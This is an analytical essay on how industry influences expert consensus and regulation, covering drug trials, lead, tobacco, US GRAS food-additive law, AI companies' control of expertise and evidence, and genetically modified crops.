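The makers of antiarrhythmic drugs also influenced how cardiologists presented their views to the government. They convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Three talks there covered how to measure whether a drug worked. One speaker said that counting cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive" and that arrhythmias could be used as the measure instead. Another argued that Lown's system for grading patients by risk was unsuitable for research. Morganroth explained how to analyse arrhythmia data. Researchers with other views were in the audience, but the organisers did not include them as speakers, so anyone who read only the talks would have thought the field agreed.

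An official scientific body can endorse a similar result. In the early 1970s the EPA was considering what to do about lead in petrol. It paid the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, for what it expected to be an independent assessment of airborne lead. Some of the panel's members, consultants and contributors had worked for the oil and lead-additive industries or received money from them, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

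The EPA decided not to base its health assessment on the 1972 report, but the lead industry used the report in public relations to say there was no health concern. The EPA could set the report aside because no law made its decision depend on the panel's agreement. Under a consensus condition, it might have had to accept the panel's verdict or show in court that the members were biased.

### Holding the only data

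A shortage of measurements can also protect a product, as the history of lead shows. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that 999 ordinary doctors out of 1,000 would fail to recognise poisoning from inhaled lead. Researchers could not readily measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. Once they could measure it in blood and compare the results with clinical studies, they found that people's exposure was excessive.

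Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, supplied some of the missing evidence by documenting how much lead had built up in the environment and in people. Even then, health evidence may not have been why lead was removed from petrol. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* attributes the removal to the damage lead did to catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust.

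If a product stays on sale until critics prove harm, a company that has the only relevant records can withhold them. If the product stays banned until someone proves it safe, the company has to produce evidence, but it also designs the studies and knows which ones it has left out. So a rule like the one Tegmark proposed, which requires the developer to make the case for safety, removes the incentive to stay silent but makes the panel more dependent on the developer's data. Chemical regulators already work this way to a large extent. Holman and Bruner cite a finding that companies do most of the safety assessment of the industrial chemicals they make.

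### Comparing sponsored research with the rest

Measuring how often sponsorship and conclusions go together requires more than individual cases. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied this in 1998 using reviews on the health effects of passive smoking. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference papers, and found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them.

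Authors with tobacco industry affiliations were "88 times more likely" than others to conclude that passive smoking was harmless, according to the British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. The figure is probably a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities. If 10% of reviews by unaffiliated authors found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of reviews by affiliated authors did.

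Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. Some of the studies were interventional, meaning they tested the effect of giving people a drink. None of the 16 interventional studies funded solely by industry had an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. If sponsorship made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results being among those 19 would be less than 1%.

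The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review combines 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review reports its findings as risk ratios, where 1 means that a given feature was equally common in sponsored and other studies.

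| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |

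If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is much weaker. It comes from four papers, which Cochrane rates as very low quality, and it is compatible with no difference or a large one in either direction. Consensus conditions are usually about whether something is safe, but the best-measured effect of sponsorship is on whether studies find that a product works.

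### What good methods leave unexplained

Scientists who work for industry often object to suspicion of their research. Brain, Stavely and Ortego, whom Holman and Bruner quote, call the assumption of bias "completely irrational" and point out that scientists in companies, universities and government come from the same institutions and often the same laboratories.

Cochrane's findings support them on the quality of the work. Sponsored studies did better than others on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment) and about as well on assigning patients to treatments and following them up. Cochrane also found no difference in the selective reporting of outcomes, which suggests that cases like gabapentin may be no more common in sponsored trials than in others. But that comparison would not detect unpublished studies.

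Companies can run rigorous trials but choose questions that suit them. An overview of clinical trials from 2006 found that most industry-funded ones compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A company could run such a trial perfectly, and get full marks on the usual checklists for bias, without learning whether a competitor's drug was better.

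Companies may also get better results because they have better products to test, or because they pay for a trial only when they expect it to succeed. The Cochrane review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but its data show only that the two go together. The correlation behind the 1.27 ratio is solid, but it is uncertain how much of it the funding caused, and the same is true of the drinks research.

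The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of unsponsored studies, which better products would not explain. Comparing conclusions with results is close to an ideal test for manipulation, because the results are already fixed and only the interpretation can vary. But the estimate is based on only six papers, and its confidence interval comes close to 1, which would mean no difference. Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews on passive smoking has a similar strength, because all the reviewers could draw on the same published literature. However, the tobacco industry may have hired reviewers who already agreed with it.

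The objection is weakest against the account of industrial selection, because that account assumes every scientist is honest and competent. Holman and Bruner support it with one historical case and a simulation, so it is still unclear how common industrial selection is.

Industry scientists can also say that they often know the most about a product, and they may be right. Regulators who judged glyphosate with access to all the data were in a better position than outsiders who had only the published studies. In cardiology, excluding everyone with industry ties would have shut out some of the researchers who helped to show that the antiarrhythmic drugs were killing patients, because they had taken money from the companies that sold the drugs.

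## "Generally recognized as safe" in American food law

American food law lets a company's own scientists decide whether experts agree that a new ingredient is safe. If they decide that experts agree, the company can start selling it. For nearly 70 years companies have been able to do this without informing the FDA, according to PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026).

The Food Additives Amendment of 1958 requires the FDA to approve a food additive before anyone sells food containing it. The amendment exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for its intended use, a status known as GRAS. People originally took the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory*.

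GRAS is a consensus condition because an ingredient needs FDA approval unless experts agree that it is safe. The statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Food Additives and GRAS Substances* (2026), limits these to "experts qualified by scientific training and experience to evaluate its safety". The rule for determining whether they agree is vaguer. Courts have said that recognition must be general but need not be unanimous, and the statute doesn't appoint anyone to declare that experts have reached it.

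The regulation 21 CFR 170.30 sets out what expert agreement must rest on, and FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* summarises it. An ingredient that people ate before 1958 can qualify if a significant number of consumers have a substantial history of eating it. Anything newer needs scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality that the FDA would require to approve it as an additive. That evidence must be generally available and accepted, because experts at large can hardly recognise an ingredient as safe if only its maker has seen the important studies. It must ordinarily be published, although unpublished studies may corroborate it.

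On paper, then, the exemption requires as much evidence as approval does. In practice, the FDA may never see that evidence.

### Who the experts are

A company with a new sweetener can give the studies to one of its own toxicologists, hire a consulting firm or have a panel assembled. Once the reviewers conclude that the sweetener is GRAS, sales can begin. The company may send the FDA a notice explaining the conclusion, but it doesn't have to.

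Neltner, Maffini and their colleagues (2013) examined 451 GRAS notices that companies voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety decision in 22.4% of cases, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study*. An employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in another 13.3%. Panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultant made the remaining 290 decisions, or 64.3%. The Food Packaging Forum reports that an independent third party never chose the experts and that one person sat on 128 of the 290 panels.

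These figures measure conflicts of interest and don't show that any verdict was wrong. The notices included no independently chosen experts whose verdicts could be compared with the others. Several food safety experts challenged the study when it came out.

The study also could not cover ingredients that companies never reported to the FDA. A 2011 estimate put their number at about 1,000 in human food. *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA's economic analysis of a reform it proposed in 2026, assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 in human and animal food. It separately counts 1,740 flavourings that no FDA regulation authorises and whose safety evaluation comes from a trade group, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association. By March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309 notices from companies. If each notice covered one substance and 2,000 ingredients went unreported, the midpoint of the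 FDA's range, then companies have explained their reasoning to the FDA for about a quarter of all these substances, including the flavourings.

A company that doesn't notify the FDA also need not disclose that an earlier panel rejected its ingredient. It could keep trying panels until one approved the ingredient, and so would benefit from repeated reviews just as an industry trying to lift a ban does. Nobody knows whether companies do this, because the system creates no public record of failed reviews.

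### Tara flour

Tara flour, made from the seed germ of the plant *Caesalpinia spinosa*, reached American consumers in 2022 with no sign that a panel had considered it. According to Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), whose author is a lawyer for people who became ill, a mill in Peru produced the flour and a Colorado company imported it. A Minnesota manufacturer then put it into frozen lentil crumbles for Daily Harvest, a food-delivery company.

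The crumbles shipped in April. People began falling ill in June, and about 470 became sick in all. Daily Harvest recalled the product and, after its own investigation, identified tara flour as the cause. The FDA asked for records showing that the company had reached a GRAS conclusion but received none, and nobody had sent the agency a notice about the flour.

In April 2024, almost two years after the recall, the FDA concluded that tara flour was not GRAS. It found no common use of the flour in food before 1958 and too little toxicity evidence to establish that it was safe. That made the flour an unapproved additive, and the agency began screening for it at ports, as Food Safety Magazine reported. The law already required general agreement among experts, but it did not require anyone to show the FDA that they had consulted experts.

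### Voluntary notices

According to *GRAS is crass* (Labs, 2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2010 that the FDA did not adequately oversee GRAS decisions. The auditors found persistent gaps in what the FDA and the public knew about GRAS ingredients.

The FDA proposed a voluntary notice procedure in 1997 and began accepting notices under it the next year. FDA (1997) also considered ending the agency's part in companies' GRAS decisions altogether. In 2016 the agency made the voluntary procedure final. Comments had urged it to make notices compulsory, but it replied that it lacked express statutory authority to do so.

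Under the 2016 rule, the FDA has 180 days to answer a notice and can take another 90. By March 2025 it had filed 1,234 notices for human food. It had answered 924 with a letter saying it had no questions, and only 17 with a letter saying the company had not provided a sufficient basis for its conclusion. It had stopped evaluating another 203 at the company's request. The remaining 90 notices were pending.

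The low number of refusals is misleading because a company that expects one can withdraw its notice and sell the ingredient anyway, without resolving the FDA's concerns. But some of the 203 withdrawals may have had nothing to do with safety, and some companies later submitted new notices that satisfied the agency.

The FDA can still challenge an ingredient once it is on sale, but only if it knows about the use in question. It asked the makers of certain caffeinated alcoholic drinks to justify their conclusion that this use of caffeine was GRAS. It then rejected the conclusion, told them the caffeine was an unsafe additive and threatened to seize the drinks. GRAS status applies to a particular use, so the finding covered caffeine in alcoholic malt beverages, not caffeine in general.

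Two nonprofits, the Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund, challenged the 2016 rule in federal court. They argued that it unlawfully gave food companies the FDA's duty to ensure food safety. The agency replied that companies already submitted many notices and that reviewing mandatory notices would take resources it needed for higher priorities. The court ruled for the FDA, and the nonprofits did not appeal. At the time, judges had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so the court decided only that the voluntary system was permissible.

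### The reform ordered in 2025

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would end companies' power to declare ingredients GRAS on their own. The rule the FDA proposed in August 2026 would still let them do this but would require them to notify the agency (NutraIngredients, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). In early October 2026 the rule was still a proposal, with public comments open until 9 December. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply (National Law Review, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*).

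Companies could still sell an ingredient both before sending the notice and while the FDA was reviewing it. If a company sent no notice, the FDA would treat that as "a factor" in choosing which substances to investigate. "Mandatory without enforcement is not mandatory at all," says Peter Lurie, head of the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, in Nutrition Insight's *US proposes self-GRAS FDA oversight and definition of ultra-processed foods*. He wants the FDA to review all new food chemicals before sale.

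For ingredients already on the market, companies could use a temporary, shorter form that identifies the substance and its uses but includes no safety data. Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that the reasons for thinking these ingredients safe would stay hidden. It also says the proposal would let companies claim GRAS status while keeping unpublished safety data from the public. That would be consistent with the existing regulation if the unpublished studies only corroborated published ones, but if the safety case depended on them, other experts could not check it.

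Marler, the lawyer in the tara flour cases, supports the proposal but doubts it would have prevented the illnesses. He thinks the flour would have moved through the same companies to the same customers, though his clients would have had better records for their lawsuits. He notes that US law already required someone in that supply chain to verify the imported flour, and the flour still reached customers.

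The proposal may not survive a legal challenge either. The Supreme Court ended the rule of deference to agencies in 2024, so judges would now look for the best reading of the 1958 law. According to the Congressional Research Service, judges may give less weight to an agency's interpretation if it has changed, and in 2016 the FDA said it had no express authority to require notices. Congress could settle the matter by legislating, and members have introduced several bills on GRAS.

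### Almost the same words in drug law

A drug can also escape the approval requirement for new drugs if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this recognition must rest on the same kind of evidence the FDA requires to approve a drug as effective. That evidence is adequate and well-controlled studies, so doctors' good experiences with a drug were not enough.

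This made the exemption far less useful as a way around approval. A company now needed controlled studies to claim it, and those studies were much of what an approval application required.

The food regulation also requires the evidence that approval would need, so a difference in the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. The drug standard is more specific. An official or a judge can check whether a controlled trial took place, whereas the food standard, "reasonable certainty of no harm", leaves more room to argue about which tests are enough. Hiring sympathetic experts also achieves less in drug law, because their opinions can't replace the trials. In food law, an opinion from experts the company chose can be the only step before sales begin.

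The lack of mandatory notice probably matters most. A drug company that can't use the exemption has to submit its data to the FDA before selling the drug, but a food company can conclude that its ingredient qualifies without telling the agency. The FDA then can't object to weak studies or a biased panel.

The drug rule can block an old drug that experts correctly believe works, because their agreement doesn't exempt it if nobody has paid for controlled trials. Food law has almost the opposite weakness. Critics of an ingredient have little chance of blocking it by disagreeing, because the company itself decides whether enough experts agree.

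### The case for leaving companies in charge

Defenders of the current system say mandatory FDA review could slow innovation and disrupt the food supply, and they doubt the agency has enough staff. They can also argue that few GRAS ingredients are known to have hurt anyone.

The argument about speed has some force against a requirement for approval before sale. In the FDA's older records, reviews ended an average of 195 days after a company filed its notice. The agency values a year of sales at very roughly $530,000 per product, so a 195-day delay would cost about $280,000. But a company that only had to notify the FDA could send the notice and start selling the same day. The FDA estimates that preparing a notice takes 180 hours, or about $12,000 at the wages it assumes.

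The FDA's own estimates also weaken the argument about its workload, at least for new ingredients. It expects compulsory notification to bring about 99 extra notices a year and assumes that two reviewers would spend 63 hours on each. That is the work of about six full-time employees, and the agency puts the total cost of review, including resubmissions, at $1.9 million a year. National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) describes the proposal as a reversal of the FDA's long-standing view that compulsory notices would take too many resources. Reviews could, however, take longer than the assumed 63 hours.

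The workload argument is stronger for ingredients already in use, because reviewing the estimated 2,000 unreported ingredients and the 1,740 flavourings at the same rate would take one person about 225 years. The shorter form for existing ingredients is therefore easier to defend, although it leaves the FDA without the evidence on most of them.

The small number of known injuries is decent evidence that GRAS ingredients rarely cause sudden illness, but weak evidence about slow harm. Tara flour made people sick within weeks, and many of them had eaten the same product. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of liver disease over 20 years would produce no such cluster, and doctors would have little reason to suspect it. The FDA says it lacks the data to estimate how much illness or death inadequately tested ingredients cause.

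The FDA's decisions on voluntary notices give the industry some support. It had no questions about 98% of the human food ingredients on which it reached a verdict. But that figure excludes withdrawn notices and covers only companies that chose to notify. For human and animal food together, the failure rate is between 2.3% and 20.9%, depending on how many withdrawals count as failures. If the 2,000 unreported ingredients failed at the same rate, between 46 and 418 would lack a sufficient basis for GRAS status. Many of those might still be harmless, but the FDA can't tell which without the companies' evidence.

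## AI companies' hold on experts, evidence and lobbying

The FDA employs scientists who can check a food company's claim that an ingredient is safe. A government would have trouble finding scientists to check a claim about superintelligence, because most of those who have trained the largest AI models work for the companies that sell them. If these employees sit on an expert panel judging the claim, their employers gain or lose from the verdict. If the law excludes them, the remaining members may never have worked on a similar system and will depend on what the company tells them.

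Tegmark wants experts with no financial stake, which means accepting the second problem. How bad that problem would be depends on how much of the expertise AI companies hold and how much they influence experts they don't employ.

### Where the expertise is

Companies released 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Universities released one on their own and five jointly with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks notable models by hand, so it isn't a census. The AI Index's steering committee includes both academics and industry experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

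Most new researchers also join companies, though the share has fallen. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in companies, universities or government in 2024, 65% went to companies, down from 77% in 2022. The number joining companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number joining universities rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the story of an academic "brain drain", though companies still hired about twice as many new PhDs as universities did.

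Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies 11.5%. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and found 383 from five leading companies and 795 from six American universities. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. These figures don't give industry's share of all safety research, because they leave out every other institution. The study also used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help decide which papers to include.

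Citations may exaggerate the companies' lead if their researchers mainly cite each other. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers and cite other research less. That could mean industry-funded researchers favor each other's work, or that companies are doing the work most worth citing. By contrast, on Stanford's list of the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. However, the list counts joint papers separately, and Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers.

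Universities have plenty of people who could look for flaws in a company's safety case, but few who have trained a frontier model. They also seldom have the data to check the company's claims about its model.

### Who gets to examine the models

Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for four. It also reports that the transparency of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on, declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

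Outsiders can rarely build a comparable model themselves. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, cite a 2020 estimate that training a model with 11 billion parameters, small even by 2023 standards, cost well over $1.3 million. They examined 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology, and found that 87 used a model someone had already trained. Companies made nearly all such models. This dependence had grown as industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Aitken and colleagues say their survey doesn't prove capture, since the same pattern would appear if companies and outside researchers were simply benefiting from working together.

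Once a model is in use, only its developer has the records of users' prompts and the model's responses, along with internal test results and reports of safety incidents. According to Strauss and colleagues, universities that get access through partnerships usually receive very little of this data and need the company's approval to publish.

A company that controls access to its platforms can affect the research done on them, as a study of social media shows. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which Meta let academics study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experiment, and the project's observer called the result "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content without telling the public,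 so the academics studied a platform with less of that content than usual. Reviewers and journal editors didn't know about the measures when they assessed the papers.

The project's researchers applied a stricter statistical standard to evidence of harm than Meta applied to evidence of benefit. People who stayed off the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 0.015, which would normally count as significant. The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes tested, which is good practice. This raised the figure to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect. Yet when Meta published its own research on the benefits of Facebook for well-being, it accepted anything below 0.1, a threshold this result would have met.

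*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* relies on selected cases, most of them about social media, so it can't show how often similar industry influence occurs in AI. Outsiders can study a chatbot more easily than a social network in one respect, because anyone can question it and record the answers. But they can't do this with a model the company hasn't released, which is the kind of model a panel would be judging when deciding whether to lift a ban.

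### What employees can say

A panel member who is paid partly in her employer's shares has a personal stake in the verdict on its products. Suppose an engineer on the panel holds $2 million of stock in her company, which can't sell its new system until the panel approves it. Voting against approval might cost her the equivalent of several years' salary. She may still vote honestly, but few conflicts of interest in food or drug regulation are as large.

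Employment terms can also limit what a company's experts say in public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists in technology companies generally sign broad non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. This makes it easy for a company to share results selectively, as the tobacco industry did. Leaked internal documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" when writing about certain topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, though Google said she had resigned.

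Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and warned them in its exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not enforce the promises.

When researchers who doubt a system's safety resign, a panel would hear more agreement from the staff who remain. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom 60 think its next system is safe enough and 40 don't. If half of the doubters resign, a government poll of the remaining researchers would find 75% in favour of the system instead of 60%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

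### Money for academics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), the best-known study of company money in university AI research, compares that money with tobacco money. Abdalla and Abdalla used CVs and personal websites to check whether each of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They then also counted professors who had worked for one of these companies, even as interns, or whose doctoral or postdoctoral work one had funded.

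| Group | Direct funding, among those with known sources | Any financial tie, among those with known sources |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Professors with a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These funding ties make it hard to decide whom to exclude from a panel. Excluding everyone who had ever taken company money would have left one of those 33 ethics researchers, and excluding only those with direct grants or awards would have left 14.

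The percentages are uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't establish the funding of 118 of the 267 professors. The overall share would be 29% if none of those 118 had received direct funding, and 73% if all of them had. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding sources had direct funding, which is also 58%. So companies seem to have funded ethics researchers at the same rate as other AI researchers, and the figures don't suggest that companies singled out their potential critics.

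Abdalla and Abdalla argue that repeated contact with companies makes academics more likely to adopt the companies' view of ethics, in which unfairness is a technical fault that engineers can fix. They did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. Their broader measure counts a summer internship 15 years ago as a tie, but they don't claim that it would bias anyone's research today.

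The tobacco comparison provides evidence of motive, which the counts don't. By 1986 the American tobacco industry's research council could point to more than $130 million spent on independent research and nearly 2,600 resulting papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the lawyers who approved grants rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The public learned this only through litigation. No comparable documents exist for the technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence academics. They also concede that the harms of AI are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that four elite universities don't represent the rest. They chose the comparison partly because it provokes a strong reaction,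 after academics who read early drafts insisted that peer review would protect them.

Readers of AI research may not know who paid for it. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched more than 10,000 papers published at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. But between 15% and 20% of the papers by purely academic teams mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, which is a partial disclosure. They also found that industry papers were no less likely than academic ones to use terms related to social impact, although a word search can't show how seriously a paper treats the subject.

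As with the food industry's research, the choice of questions can matter as much as the conclusions. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems of products in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical advice and copyright.

### Who pays for the tests

Epoch AI, which supplies Stanford's count of notable models, also made one of the best-known tests of AI. In November 2024 it published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It disclosed only in December that OpenAI had paid for the work, as OpenAI announced that its o3 model had far outscored every earlier system on the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Several of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing that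 role earlier, but admitted it should have pressed for more openness. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

None of this shows the score was wrong. The late disclosure matters because people treated FrontierMath as an outside check on companies such as OpenAI, as readers had treated the 2000 glyphosate review as a check on Monsanto. A panel relying on the score in December 2024 would have had to take OpenAI's word that it hadn't trained on the answers.

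There are hardly any outside tests of how much AI research is now done by AI systems, a question that matters a great deal for superintelligence. The main measures come from the AI companies, which use their own staff and records. If a consensus condition depended on how close AI was to improving itself without human help, the companies under the ban would hold most of the evidence.

### Asking for more evidence

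A company may be able to avoid regulation if lawmakers believe that the evidence of danger is still too thin, even when scientists don't agree that its product is safe. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He said that AI regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

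Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence before regulating can be self-defeating. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little reason to release it. Lawyers advise businesses to avoid putting dangers in writing, because the documents could later help someone sue them. If governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, the evidence may never appear.

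Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, for example by forbidding its release. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of information can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but say it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process measures, including protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared, including the United States and the European Union, fully required independent risk assessments.

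They also examine *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article in which 17 researchers call for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. Five of the 17 had business ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had founded AI companies. A note later added to the article said that some contributors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them. This was poor practice, but it doesn't show that the article's argument would have been different without those five, and the 12 people with no such undisclosed ties also signed it.

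*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues from history and does not measure any delay. Its examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the people raising the alarm turned out to be right. A fair test would also include false alarms, where officials who asked for more evidence would have been right to wait. This objection weakens the case for process rules less than it weakens the historical comparison, because registering a harmless model is a small burden.

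Demands for more evidence help the companies today because AI development is mostly legal, but under the Statement's prohibition such demands would help supporters of the ban. Casper and colleagues' process rules would be useful in either case, because a panel with more information has less excuse for delay.

### What the campaigns want

Academics can be useful to lobbyists because lawmakers see them as independent. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Eric Schmidt, then of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Google also organised a conference for policy makers in an effort to change the debate about competition law, and invited a "token Google critic" for balance. Companies also lobby against each other. Google has dismissed work by the Campaign for Accountability, one of its critics, on the ground that Oracle, a rival, was paying for it.

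The largest division in AI is over who should make the rules and how soon. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to rely on existing law until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Anthropic has given money to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Neither group is asking for the prohibition in the Statement, so a lawmaker who heard only from these two would hear arguments about how to regulate frontier AI but none for stopping it.

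### Whether insiders form one interest

The companies also split over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A panel with one member from each company might therefore disagree about a particular rule, but their interests would be much closer on whether to lift a ban on the product the companies all hope to sell.

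Individual employees are harder to predict. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research on the harm Instagram did to teenagers' mental health, and four more Meta staff later gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding risks to children. All of them knew things outsiders didn't, and a rule excluding anyone who had ever worked for a technology company would have excluded them. But they had to break with their employers, or risk doing so, before the public heard from them. The conflict of interest therefore seems to come more from still depending on a company than from having worked at one.

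The comparison with tobacco is weakest here, because AI executives also warn about the dangers of AI. Tobacco and asbestos companies hid what they knew about the dangers of their products, whereas in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Such warnings can still be good for business, because a company that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Rules can favour large companies. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to practices such as risk assessment. A law requiring these practices would demand little new work from the three companies, while a newcomer would have to build the same procedures from scratch. Talk of future catastrophe may distract from present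 complaints. Strauss and colleagues found that when AI companies disclose risks, they focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore harm from their own commercial decisions, although they already face lawsuits over copyright and over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

But a warning that benefits the person who gives it may still be true, and a company that only wanted publicity would be taking a risk by giving people reasons to ban its product. The scrutiny and limits a company will accept are a better sign of its sincerity. Supporting a rule it already follows requires almost no change from it. Marketing would be a much less plausible explanation if the company gave its internal test results to critics it didn't choose, or accepted a limit that would hold back its own next model more than its rivals'.

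## How opponents kept the safety of genetically modified crops in dispute

Seed companies and many scientists say experts agree that the genetically modified (GM) crops on sale are safe, and opponents ask for more evidence. Delay helps the opponents wherever the law bans a GM crop until regulators approve it.

Farmers have grown GM crops widely since the mid-1990s, nearly always with one or both of two traits. One lets the plant survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate. The other lets it kill certain insects by producing a protein from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). In 2015 these crops covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the main American review of their effects.

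### What the assessments found

The committee of 20 that wrote the review heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public. It compared the composition of GM and conventional foods, and examined animal feeding experiments and records of livestock health from before and after farmers began using GM feed. It found no differences that pointed to a higher health risk from the GM foods then on sale than from their conventional counterparts.

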